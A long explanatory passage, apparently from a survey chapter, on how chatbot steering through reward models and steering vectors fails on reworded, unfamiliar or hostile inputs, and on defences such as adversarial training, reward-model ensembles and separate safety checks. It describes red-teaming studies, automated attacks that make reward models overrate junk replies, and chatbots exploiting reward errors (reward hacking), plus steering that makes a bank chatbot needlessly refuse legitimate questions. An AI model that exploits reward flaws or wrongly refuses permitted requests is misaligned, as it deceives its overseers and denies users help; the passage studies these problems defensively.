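Hostile users search for contexts in which the steering fails, but ordinary users can also reach them by accident, through a typo, a new subject or an unusually worded request. The steering may then have no effect, so the chatbot performs like the base model, or it may make the wanted reply rarer than it would be without steering.

In the Lisbon example, steering at β = 0.5 raised the probability of the Lisbon question from 10% to 66%. Suppose the user phrases her message in a way that did not appear in the reward model's training data. If the reward model gives all three replies the same score, the probability drops back to 10%. If it swaps the scores of the Lisbon question and "That sounds fun.", the probability drops to 0.3%.

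These failures can produce the same average. The chatbot would ask the Lisbon question 53% of the time overall if the scores were swapped for one user in five, or if the steering had no effect on 23% of users and worked on everyone else. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at individual inputs, changing one thing while keeping the meaning or the goal fixed.

### Rewording the conversation

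*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models respond to such changes. The researchers started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. They edited the items in 28 ways that should not affect which reply is better. For example, a language model paraphrased the prompt and both replies, or a program added typos or put ten quotation marks on each side of every text. Both replies were usually edited the same way, so any loss of style should have hurt them equally. The researchers then measured how much less often the reward model scored the better reply higher after the edits.

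The researchers tested ten leading reward models, and both large and small models lost accuracy. Accuracy fell below 50% in many cases, mostly with the more contrived edits, so the reward model would have steered toward the worse reply more often than the better one. One edit exposed the use of formatting as a shortcut. In the mathematics items, every correct solution put its answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as little as 73%.

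They give more detailed figures for a reward model that they trained themselves on open-ended conversations.

| Test items | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, average over all edits | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Chat with subtle differences | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |

The 5-point drop in accuracy on ordinary chat nearly doubles the error rate, from 6.4% to about 11.4%. The share of pairs that change order could be larger than 5%, because paraphrasing may correct some rankings while it reverses others. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most on safety items. The training data had no examples specifically about safety, so these items combined an unfamiliar subject with unfamiliar wording.

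The reward would still affect training on subtle chat items, even though its 54.1% accuracy on them is close to guessing, because a reward model of this kind rarely gives two replies exactly the same score. It would push in the right direction on slightly more than half of the pairs and in the wrong direction on the rest. How hard it pushes depends on the gap between the scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues found that some edits barely changed the rankings but changed the scores a lot. Such edits can strengthen or weaken the steering without changing its direction.

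Some of these edits, such as misplacing letters in half of the words, are harsher than anything a normal user would do. The paraphrases are more realistic, although a language model wrote them and the researchers checked only a small number by hand.

Unstable scores also seem to affect the replies users would receive. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a reply and its paraphrase similar scores, the average drop in ordinary chat shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9, but accuracy on the original wording fell by 3.1 points. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies. A language model rated the picks from the model trained on paraphrases as better in up to 59% of comparisons.

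*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a more reassuring result: the reward models' preferences persisted after a language model reworded every reply. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a reward model that loses 5 points to paraphrasing still keeps most of its preferences, and fluent rewriting is a much milder test than typos or stray quotation marks.

### Changing what the user asks for

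A good reward model should keep its ranking of responses when the user rephrases a request and change it when the user wants something else. Robustness to wording isn't enough by itself, because a reward model that ignored the user's message would be perfectly robust.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested both. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in style, for instance in how formal, technical or long they were. The models then wrote four requests, each suited to a different reply. One task was to explain armed robbery. A short, formal reply suited a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suited a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request came in three wordings.

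The researchers tested 24 reward models. The table compares a trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with two much larger general language models acting as judges. The last column shows how often all three wordings of a request produced the same ranking of the four replies.

| Reward model | Right in a pair | Right reply ranked first | Same ranking for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
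| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four replies | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four replies | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one reply at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one reply at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the request would give the same ranking every time. It would get 50% in the first column, 25% in the second and 100% in the last. Even the best reward models chose the right reply only about twice as often as such a model would, so best-of-4 sampling with any of them would return a reply in the wrong style about half the time.

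The last column understates how stable the models would be in use, because it counts a swap between the third and fourth replies as a failure even though best-of-4 sampling would send the same reply either way. But this can't explain why Skywork was so much more stable than Qwen3-235B when the two were equally accurate.

Judges that score one reply at a time probably fail in a different way. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, was right on only 43.8% of pairs with this method, which looks worse than guessing. But such a judge may often give both replies the same score, and the test counts ties as errors. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't distinguish ties, which give the chatbot no guidance, from reversed rankings, which give it bad guidance.

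*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found a similar pattern outside dialogue, in models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. It kept the robot's behaviour the same and changed only the instruction's wording. When the wording switched between describing an action and describing its goal, some general models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout, reversed their verdict on more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much steadier. Together with Zhou and Li's results, this suggests that training on reward data improves stability more than increasing model size does.

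Language models wrote all of Zhou and Li's requests and replies, so real users' phrasing could produce different results. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with any of these rewards. The results cover only English, since Zhou and Li removed all non-English prompts, and Wu and colleagues used Spanish only to paraphrase English sentences by translating them into Spanish and back. A proper test of other languages would translate the same conversations and replies and check whether the rankings changed. Even if they didn't, the steered chatbot might behave differently in another language, because its base probabilities differ between languages and the KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in training.

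### Adding a direction to the model's internal state

Developers can also steer a chatbot without scoring its replies at all. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which a program adds to the activations to make some behaviour more likely. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common way of making one:

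1. The researchers give the model a question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the wanted behaviour.
2. They record the activations at one layer when the text ends with the wanted answer's letter, and again when it ends with the other letter.
3. They subtract the second list from the first and average the differences over many questions. The result is the vector v.
4. When the model is in use, a program adds λ·v to its activations at that layer, where λ sets the strength.

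Like a reward model, the vector comes from pairs of better and worse answers. But a reward model scores each new reply in its context, while a steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the conversation is about. This takes very little compute, but nothing checks whether adding them helps in a particular case.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect as the difference between the model's scores for the wanted and unwanted answers, which is the logarithm of the odds between them. They took this difference at seven strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. The slope can be compared with a gap between rewards, because a slope of 2 at λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by e² ≈ 7.4, as a reward gap of 2 does at β = 1. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

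They tested 40 behaviours, including flattery, political opinions and willingness to be corrected, on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For every behaviour, the slope varied widely between questions and was negative for some. For several behaviours, it was negative for almost half. Behaviours with a low typical slope often had two separate groups of questions. Sometimes the vector pushed answers the right way for one group and the wrong way for the other, which made its average effect look small.

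Part of the variation came from the layout of the question. Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that the wanted answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No where those were the options. Even so, some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was B, and others when it was A. For some behaviours this explained much of the variation, but for others most of it remained unexplained.

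The researchers then kept the questions the same and changed the instructions around them. They made a vector with a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and concise, then used it again after adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as one telling the model that humans were watching it. In some tests, the system message encouraged the behaviour and the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

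Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original instructions were usually still easy to steer under the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. This measures only whether the behaviours stay in the same order, so it would be 1 even if every effect had halved. The effects did get weaker on average, especially for Qwen.

The vectors also tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. That relationship was weak, but it is inconvenient for developers, who most need steering where the model doesn't already behave as they want.

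These results come from multiple-choice questions and fairly old models. Earlier research found that a model's answers to such questions generally match its behavior in free conversation, but an effect that depends on the letter A or B may have no direct equivalent in conversation. The study does show that a method can work on average and still do harm on a large share of ordinary inputs. It doesn't show which kind of steering is more reliable, because Tan and colleagues didn't test reward-based steering on the same questions.

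### Keeping a service chatbot on topic

Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *EnSToM*, used steering vectors to keep chatbots on topic. A bank's chatbot, for example, should help a customer order cheques but decline to discuss the history of the Federal Reserve. In their test, the chatbot receives instructions for a scenario, a recorded conversation and one new message, which is either on topic or off topic. GPT-4o then judges whether the chatbot answered or refused. The researchers made the vector from 100 examples in ten banking scenarios and tested it on 550 on-topic and 550 off-topic messages from other scenarios.

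With instructions alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered nearly all on-topic questions but refused only 28% of off-topic ones. Adding a fixed vector pointing toward refusal raised that figure to 80%, but it also made the bank's chatbot refuse legitimate questions, such as how to add a cover to a chequebook order.

To avoid this, Suh and colleagues vary the vector's strength with the model's uncertainty. Before replying, the chatbot generates two trial tokens, and a program measures the entropy, H, of the token probabilities read from an intermediate layer. At layer 16, off-topic messages usually had lower entropy than on-topic ones. The strength at that layer is

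1.5 / (1 + exp(5(H − 7.5))).

It falls from 1.39 at an entropy of 7 to 0.75 at 7.5 and 0.11 at 8, so a small difference in entropy almost switches the steering on or off.

| Method | Off-topic messages refused | On-topic messages answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 28.2% | 93.8% | 61.0% |
| Fixed vector | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Scaled vector, best average | 70.9% | 89.5% | 80.2% |
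| Scaled vector, most refusals | 81.0% | 74.7% | 77.9% |

Scaling the vector helped, but the average weights on-topic and off-topic messages equally, and a bank's customers probably ask mostly about banking. Compared with instructions alone, the best scaled vector gains 42.7 points on off-topic messages and loses 4.3 on on-topic ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about one message in eleven is off topic. Even below that share, a bank might prefer it if an off-topic answer could cause more trouble than an unnecessary refusal.

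The researchers also report how strong the steering was for each type of message, which helps separate the causes of failure. The chatbot still answered about 29% of off-topic messages. In roughly 70% of those cases, the program had steered hard, with a strength of at least 1, but the vector wasn't enough to prevent an answer. On-topic messages failed mainly because of too much steering. The program gave 40% of them a strength of at least 1, and these accounted for about three quarters of the on-topic failures. Better detection of off-topic messages would therefore reduce needless refusals but do much less to prevent off-topic answers.

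Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the entropies of the two types overlap, which can produce the opposite of the intended effect. They also chose the layer and the threshold by hand, and the right values depend on the model. For Ministral-8B, they had to use a different layer and a threshold of 3.0 instead of 7.5. On that model, the method raised refusals of off-topic messages from 25% to 63% and lowered answers to on-topic messages from 98% to 91%.

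New subjects caused surprisingly little difficulty. The researchers kept the banking test and the threshold but made the vector from examples in another field.

| Source of the vector | Off-topic messages refused | On-topic messages answered |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 71% | 89% |
| Education | 67% | 92% |
| Health | 66% | 93% |
| Insurance | 64% | 93% |

The vectors from other fields produced slightly fewer refusals of both kinds, so the average hardly changed. The reward-trained agents in the fantasy game LIGHT did worse, losing much of their advantage in new settings. But refusing is also an easier task to transfer than persuading a stranger, which depends on who the stranger is, because refusing a question about history takes much the same form in a bank as in a school. The conversations for every field were also written by GPT-4-turbo, so they may resemble one another more than real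 ones would.

### Long conversations

The banking test shows whether a chatbot keeps to its scenario for one reply. It is weaker evidence about a whole conversation, because Suh and colleagues supply the earlier turns, so the steered chatbot never has to continue from its own mistakes.

Wrong refusals add up even when the error rate is constant. If failures were independent, a customer who asked ten legitimate questions would get at least one wrong refusal 67% of the time with the best scaled vector and 47% with instructions alone. Drift is a further problem, in which the error rate itself rises as the conversation goes on. A researcher would measure drift by putting the same test message at different points in a conversation, keeping the instructions and goal fixed, and comparing the failure rates.

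Some drift seems likely. In Saleh and colleagues' self-play, longer conversations often degenerated. Each off-topic answer also becomes part of the context and makes another more likely, much as in attacks spread over several turns.

Drift can make steering seem to fail even when its effect hasn't changed. As with hostile users, the reward may still multiply the odds of a good reply by the same factor, but the base model starts with lower odds.

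The remedy depends on whether the base model's behaviour or the effect of the steering has changed. The failure rate alone isn't enough to tell, but a researcher can find out by running the steered and unsteered models on the same conversation up to the same point. If their odds of failure still differ by the same factor as before, the base model's behaviour has changed, and the chatbot needs stronger steering or a reminder of its instructions. If the two models behave alike, the steering has stopped working in that context. If the steered model does worse, the steering has reversed, and strengthening it would do more damage.

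## Which measures make the steering more reliable?

The failures described so far have different causes, so no single measure fixes all of them. For example, training on hostile messages can prepare a chatbot for attacks, but it won't correct a reward model that overrates flattery. Most measures also have drawbacks, usually extra computation or more needless refusals.

### Training on attempts to break the model

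The most direct way to prepare a model for hostile users is to pay people to act like them. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) did this with a classifier for offensive messages, first trained on comments from Wikipedia discussions. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers added 1,000 successful messages to the training data, along with harmless ones, and retrained the classifier. In the next round, workers had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one.

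The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Their messages also became subtler. When workers wrote offensive messages with no classifier to fool, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. In the third adversarial round, only 1.2% did, and more of the messages relied on negation.

The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages. The zeros are by design, because the workers kept only messages that the original classifier had missed.

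| Added training data | Wikipedia comments | Plain offensive messages | Round 1 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 plain offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 13.7 |
| Attacks from round 1 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 32.1 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 59.9 |

Some of the benefit carried over to new attacks. The classifier trained only on round 1 did more than twice as well on round 3 as the one trained on three times as many plain messages. But it still did far worse than the classifier trained on round 3 attacks.

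The researchers then let workers attack within a conversation, where a remark such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" can be harmless or terrible depending on the question. The average score rose again, to 2.89, even though the workers faced the best classifier so far. Dinan and colleagues report that 76.8% of these messages got past the classifier. That would imply a score closer to 4.7, so the setback may have been larger.

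People who attack a chatbot usually want to make it say something bad, which is a different task from getting an insult past a classifier. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, had crowdworkers try to goad several chatbots into unsafe replies. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations, and three other people checked the labels. The workers got better with practice, both across conversations and within each one. Each further message raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15%, so the odds were roughly five times as high at the end of a 14-message conversation as at the start.

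Telling workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing made their messages less offensive but doubled the odds that they would judge the chatbot's reply unsafe. Separate raters saw a smaller increase, about a fifth. This fits Yu and Sagae's finding that inoffensive messages can be effective attacks.

A classifier trained on these conversations and the older data scored 80.8 on new conversations of the same kind. A classifier of the same size trained on the older data alone, which included the messages from *Build it Break it Fix it*, scored only 60.7. Training on one kind of attack therefore helped only partly against another. Training on only the last message of each conversation still gave 78.3, so most of the improvement came from the adversarial messages themselves.

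### Automating the search

Finding failures by hand is slow and expensive, so some recent work trains a model to do it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attack the reward model instead of the chatbot, because any chatbot trained on a flawed reward may learn to exploit it. They train a language model to write replies that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores low. It succeeded in more than 80% of attempts against leading reward models, some of which gave high scores to replies with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

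The researchers then pair about 1,000 of these bad replies with better ordinary ones, add the pairs to the training data, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeds. By itself, this shows only that the reward model has learned to resist the attack it was trained on.

More convincingly, chatbots could train on the new reward model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit it. This training searches only for replies that score highly, not for replies on which two reward models disagree, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of search. But the method is unlikely to find bad replies that both reward models overrate.

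### Using several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a bad reply is less likely to get a high score from all of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

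In the Lisbon example, a faulty reward model gave a flattering but nonsensical reply a score of 8, although its true value was 0. Suppose two other reward models score it 1 and 0, and the three models' scores match for every other reply. The mean score for the nonsensical reply is 3 and the variance is (5² + 2² + 3²)/3 ≈ 12.7, so with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 3 − 6.3 = −3.3. The table shows how often the exact solution from the first section would then produce that reply.

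| Score used | Score of the nonsense | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward model alone | 8 | 58% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Mean | 3 | 0.9% | 4.6% | 34% |
| Lowest | 0 | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −3.3 | 0.002% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Taking the mean helps a great deal, but strong enough steering still produces the nonsense, because its mean score of 3 is higher than that of any good reply. Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one reward model scores the nonsense correctly. But one mistaken low score can then make a good reply rank too low. An excellent question about Lisbon that scored 4, 4 and 1 would rank below a plainer question that scored 2 from all three models.

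The variance penalty has an odd result here, since −3.3 is lower than any of the three scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that it can be too pessimistic in this way. They derive another rule by imagining an opponent who may shift weight toward the low scores but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. With k reward models, this gives

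−β · log[(1/k) · Σ exp(−Rᵢ/β)],

which always lies between the lowest score and the mean. In the example it gives 0.79 at β = 1 and 0.27 at β = 0.25. It approaches the mean when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles (groups of reward models), but by their formula, the typical error in the variance is 71% with five reward models and would be 100% with three.

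### How well ensembles work

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement, as Gao and colleagues had done, and trained five small reward models on its labels. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Best-of-n sampling showed no over-optimisation, even with 12,500 candidate replies, when they used the lowest of the five scores or penalised variance among them. Using the mean score led to over-optimisation when some labels were reversed. With reversed labels, ensembles raised the final quality by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model.

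In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which made the replies noticeably worse.

Results with human preferences were less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of five reward models did better than single reward models on both summaries and conversations with an assistant, but did not eliminate exploitation of reward model errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were lists. Several of the ensemble's reward models had pushed chatbots toward lists when used alone, so combining them did not remove the bias.

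Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score worked less well than the other rules, while taking the mean usually worked as well as any. Hahami and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score discards all the others, which hurts when the ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes. Another problem is that training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one reward model might score every reply five points lower than the others do. The lowest score would then always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

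Using more varied reward models also helps. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, the chosen reply beat the base model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. Five reward models that differed only in their final training raised this to 87.3%, and five that also differed in their original language training raised it to 90%. The second kind of ensemble requires training five language models from scratch, which few developers can afford. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less computation, such as one shared network with several output layers, but sharing most of the network probably makes the scores more alike.

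Ensembles are still a standard suggestion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists them as a practical defence, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also proposes reducing the reward where human annotators disagree. But disagreement isn't always a warning sign. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality on ordinary replies (−0.05), compared with −0.70 on replies from their adversary, which was trained to produce disagreement. Penalising every small disagreement therefore adds noise where the reward model was already working.

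*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on recorded data can exploit the reward more when they later train on their own new replies. The result comes from reasoning models, so it may not apply to chatbots.

### Training the reward to ignore rewording

An ensemble does little for a user with an unusual writing style if every member misinterprets that style. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on paraphrases, and it also lost less accuracy from edits it had not been trained on, such as typos and added quotation marks.

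A smaller loss doesn't always mean a better reward model, however. The table compares this more robust version with the standard one.

| Test items | Original wording, standard → robust | Edited wording, standard → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Chat with subtle differences | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |

On the first two kinds of item, the robust model lost some accuracy on familiar wording but gained accuracy on edited wording. On safety items it was less accurate on both, although its scores changed less from one wording to another. A developer who looked only at the drop in accuracy between familiar and edited wording would have counted the safety result as a success.

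### Checks and fallback replies

Another approach leaves the steered model unchanged and adds a separate check. In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue study, a classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's planned reply. If it flagged either, the program replaced the reply with an invitation to discuss a randomly chosen safe topic. The researchers also tried training the Blender model to give such replies itself, an early version of a method BlenderBot 3x's developers used later. People judged the replies to 180 hostile conversations.

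| System | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| Blender, 2.7 billion parameters | 55.0% |
| Blender trained to change the subject | 78.3% |
| Blender with a separate check, older training data | 83.9% |
| Blender with a separate check, trained on attacks on chatbots | 94.4% |

The last system was about as engaging as the original Blender in human comparisons. Its remaining error rate corresponds to ten unsafe replies. But the test conversations came from the same kind of crowdwork as the classifier's training data. They were also fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt to the new defence. A live test would probably have been harder, since Xu and colleagues had found that workers got better with practice. A separate check also takes extra computation, and anyone who downloads the model can remove the check.

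The other drawback is false alarms. The precision and recall figures in *Build it Break it Fix it* imply that, in 1,000 Wikipedia comments of which 100 are offensive, the original classifier would catch about 82 and wrongly flag 14 harmless ones. After three rounds of attacks and retraining, it would catch 86 and wrongly flag 35. If only 10 in 1,000 messages were offensive and the error rates stayed the same, about four out of five messages flagged by the retrained classifier would be harmless, so a chatbot that changed the subject after every flag would mostly interrupt users who had said nothing offensive.

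A safety classifier detects offensive content, so it may miss a message that is merely unfamiliar. One way to detect unfamiliarity is to score a reply with several reward models and measure how much the scores differ. Bukharin and colleagues counted a reply as unusual if this difference was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary replies. They used this test to select training examples, but it could also determine when to stop steering. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about one ordinary reply in 40 would trigger a false alarm.

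The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Sending the base model's reply does little harm to a user who has made a few typos, since the chatbot only loses the benefit of steering for one turn. It also prevents an inaccurate reward from steering the reply the wrong way. It is a poor response to an attack, though, because the base Blender model gave unsafe replies to 45% of the hostile conversations. A safe canned reply suits attacks better but annoys everyone else. The program therefore has to distinguish hostile messages from odd ones as well as detect unusual messages.

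Detection can also fail on the unfamiliar inputs it is meant to catch. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to be overconfident about inputs far from their training data, where all the members may make the same wrong guess. They suggest measuring distance from the training data directly. The entropy signal in Suh and colleagues' topic filter was also imperfect.

### Steering with written guidelines

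Developers can also write down what they want as guidelines in the form "if x, then y", as in *Dialguide* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2022). For example, if the user mentions learning a musical instrument, the chatbot might be instructed to ask how long they have been playing. A program first finds guidelines that fit the conversation. The chatbot then writes a reply that follows one of them, or another model checks whether a reply follows one.

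The first step, finding the relevant guidelines, is difficult. For each conversation, the program had ten candidate guidelines, about three of which were relevant. A keyword search placed 30.8% of the relevant guidelines in its top three, roughly the same as random selection would. The best trained model placed 78.1% in its top three and 94.5% in its top five. A real chatbot might have hundreds of guidelines to search, and if it misses the right one, its response isn't steered.

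To test the checking step, annotators took replies that followed a guideline and changed them just enough to break it. These adversarial examples are near misses, not messages from hostile users. Without training on near misses, the checker was 90.7% accurate on ordinary examples and 86.2% accurate on a set that included near misses. After training on them, its accuracy was 90.8% and 89.2%, respectively.

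Those averages show little of the difference on near misses, which made up only about a fifth of the second set. Calculated from the totals, accuracy on the near misses alone rose from about 68% to 83%. Annotators wrote the training and test examples in the same way, so the improvement might be smaller for other kinds of subtle violation.

Guidelines are easier to change than a trained reward because a developer can add or correct one without retraining. The developer can also read a guideline to see what the chatbot should do. But a guideline covers only the situations its author thought of, while a reward model scores replies in every context, though sometimes inaccurately. Rewards also work better for goals that are delayed or a matter of degree. It is hard to write an if-then rule for winning someone over after five turns when nobody knows which replies work. A developer can combine the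 two by using the guideline checker as a reward and choosing the candidate reply it rates most likely to comply. This could favor replies that the checker wrongly rates as compliant, a risk with any reward model.

### Do larger models help?

Using a larger model may not remove the need for such measures. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested classifiers of different sizes on tasks such as spotting spam. The attacks added ten tokens to the end of a text to make the model misclassify it. Without special training, larger models tended to resist slightly better, but random differences in training could affect resistance more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

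The effect was clearer when the researchers trained models on successful attacks. Larger models, up to about a billion parameters, learned faster and became more robust. After ten rounds of training on film reviews, a stronger version of the same attack succeeded about half the time against the smaller models and less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. Training on random tokens also gave some protection against a method that chose tokens deliberately, but only in the larger models.

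That is encouraging evidence that robustness carries over between attacks, although both attacks put strange tokens in the same place. FAR.AI suggests that the larger models may have learned only to ignore a suspicious ending, which would not help against a polite question. The larger models also took more computation to train, so part of their advantage might disappear if the smaller ones were trained with the same amount.

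In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue study, a larger model helped less against attacks that were less like those in its training data. Increasing a safety classifier from 128 million to 311 million parameters raised its score from 80.4 to 85.9 on the kind of attack used in training, but its score on attacks against chatbots, which it had not seen, went from 61.0 to 60.7.

More recent results on reward models also give little reason to rely on size alone. In 2025, Bukharin and colleagues made reward models fail, including one with 340 billion parameters. In Zhou and Li's 2026 comparison, a small model trained to give rewards matched a far larger general one.
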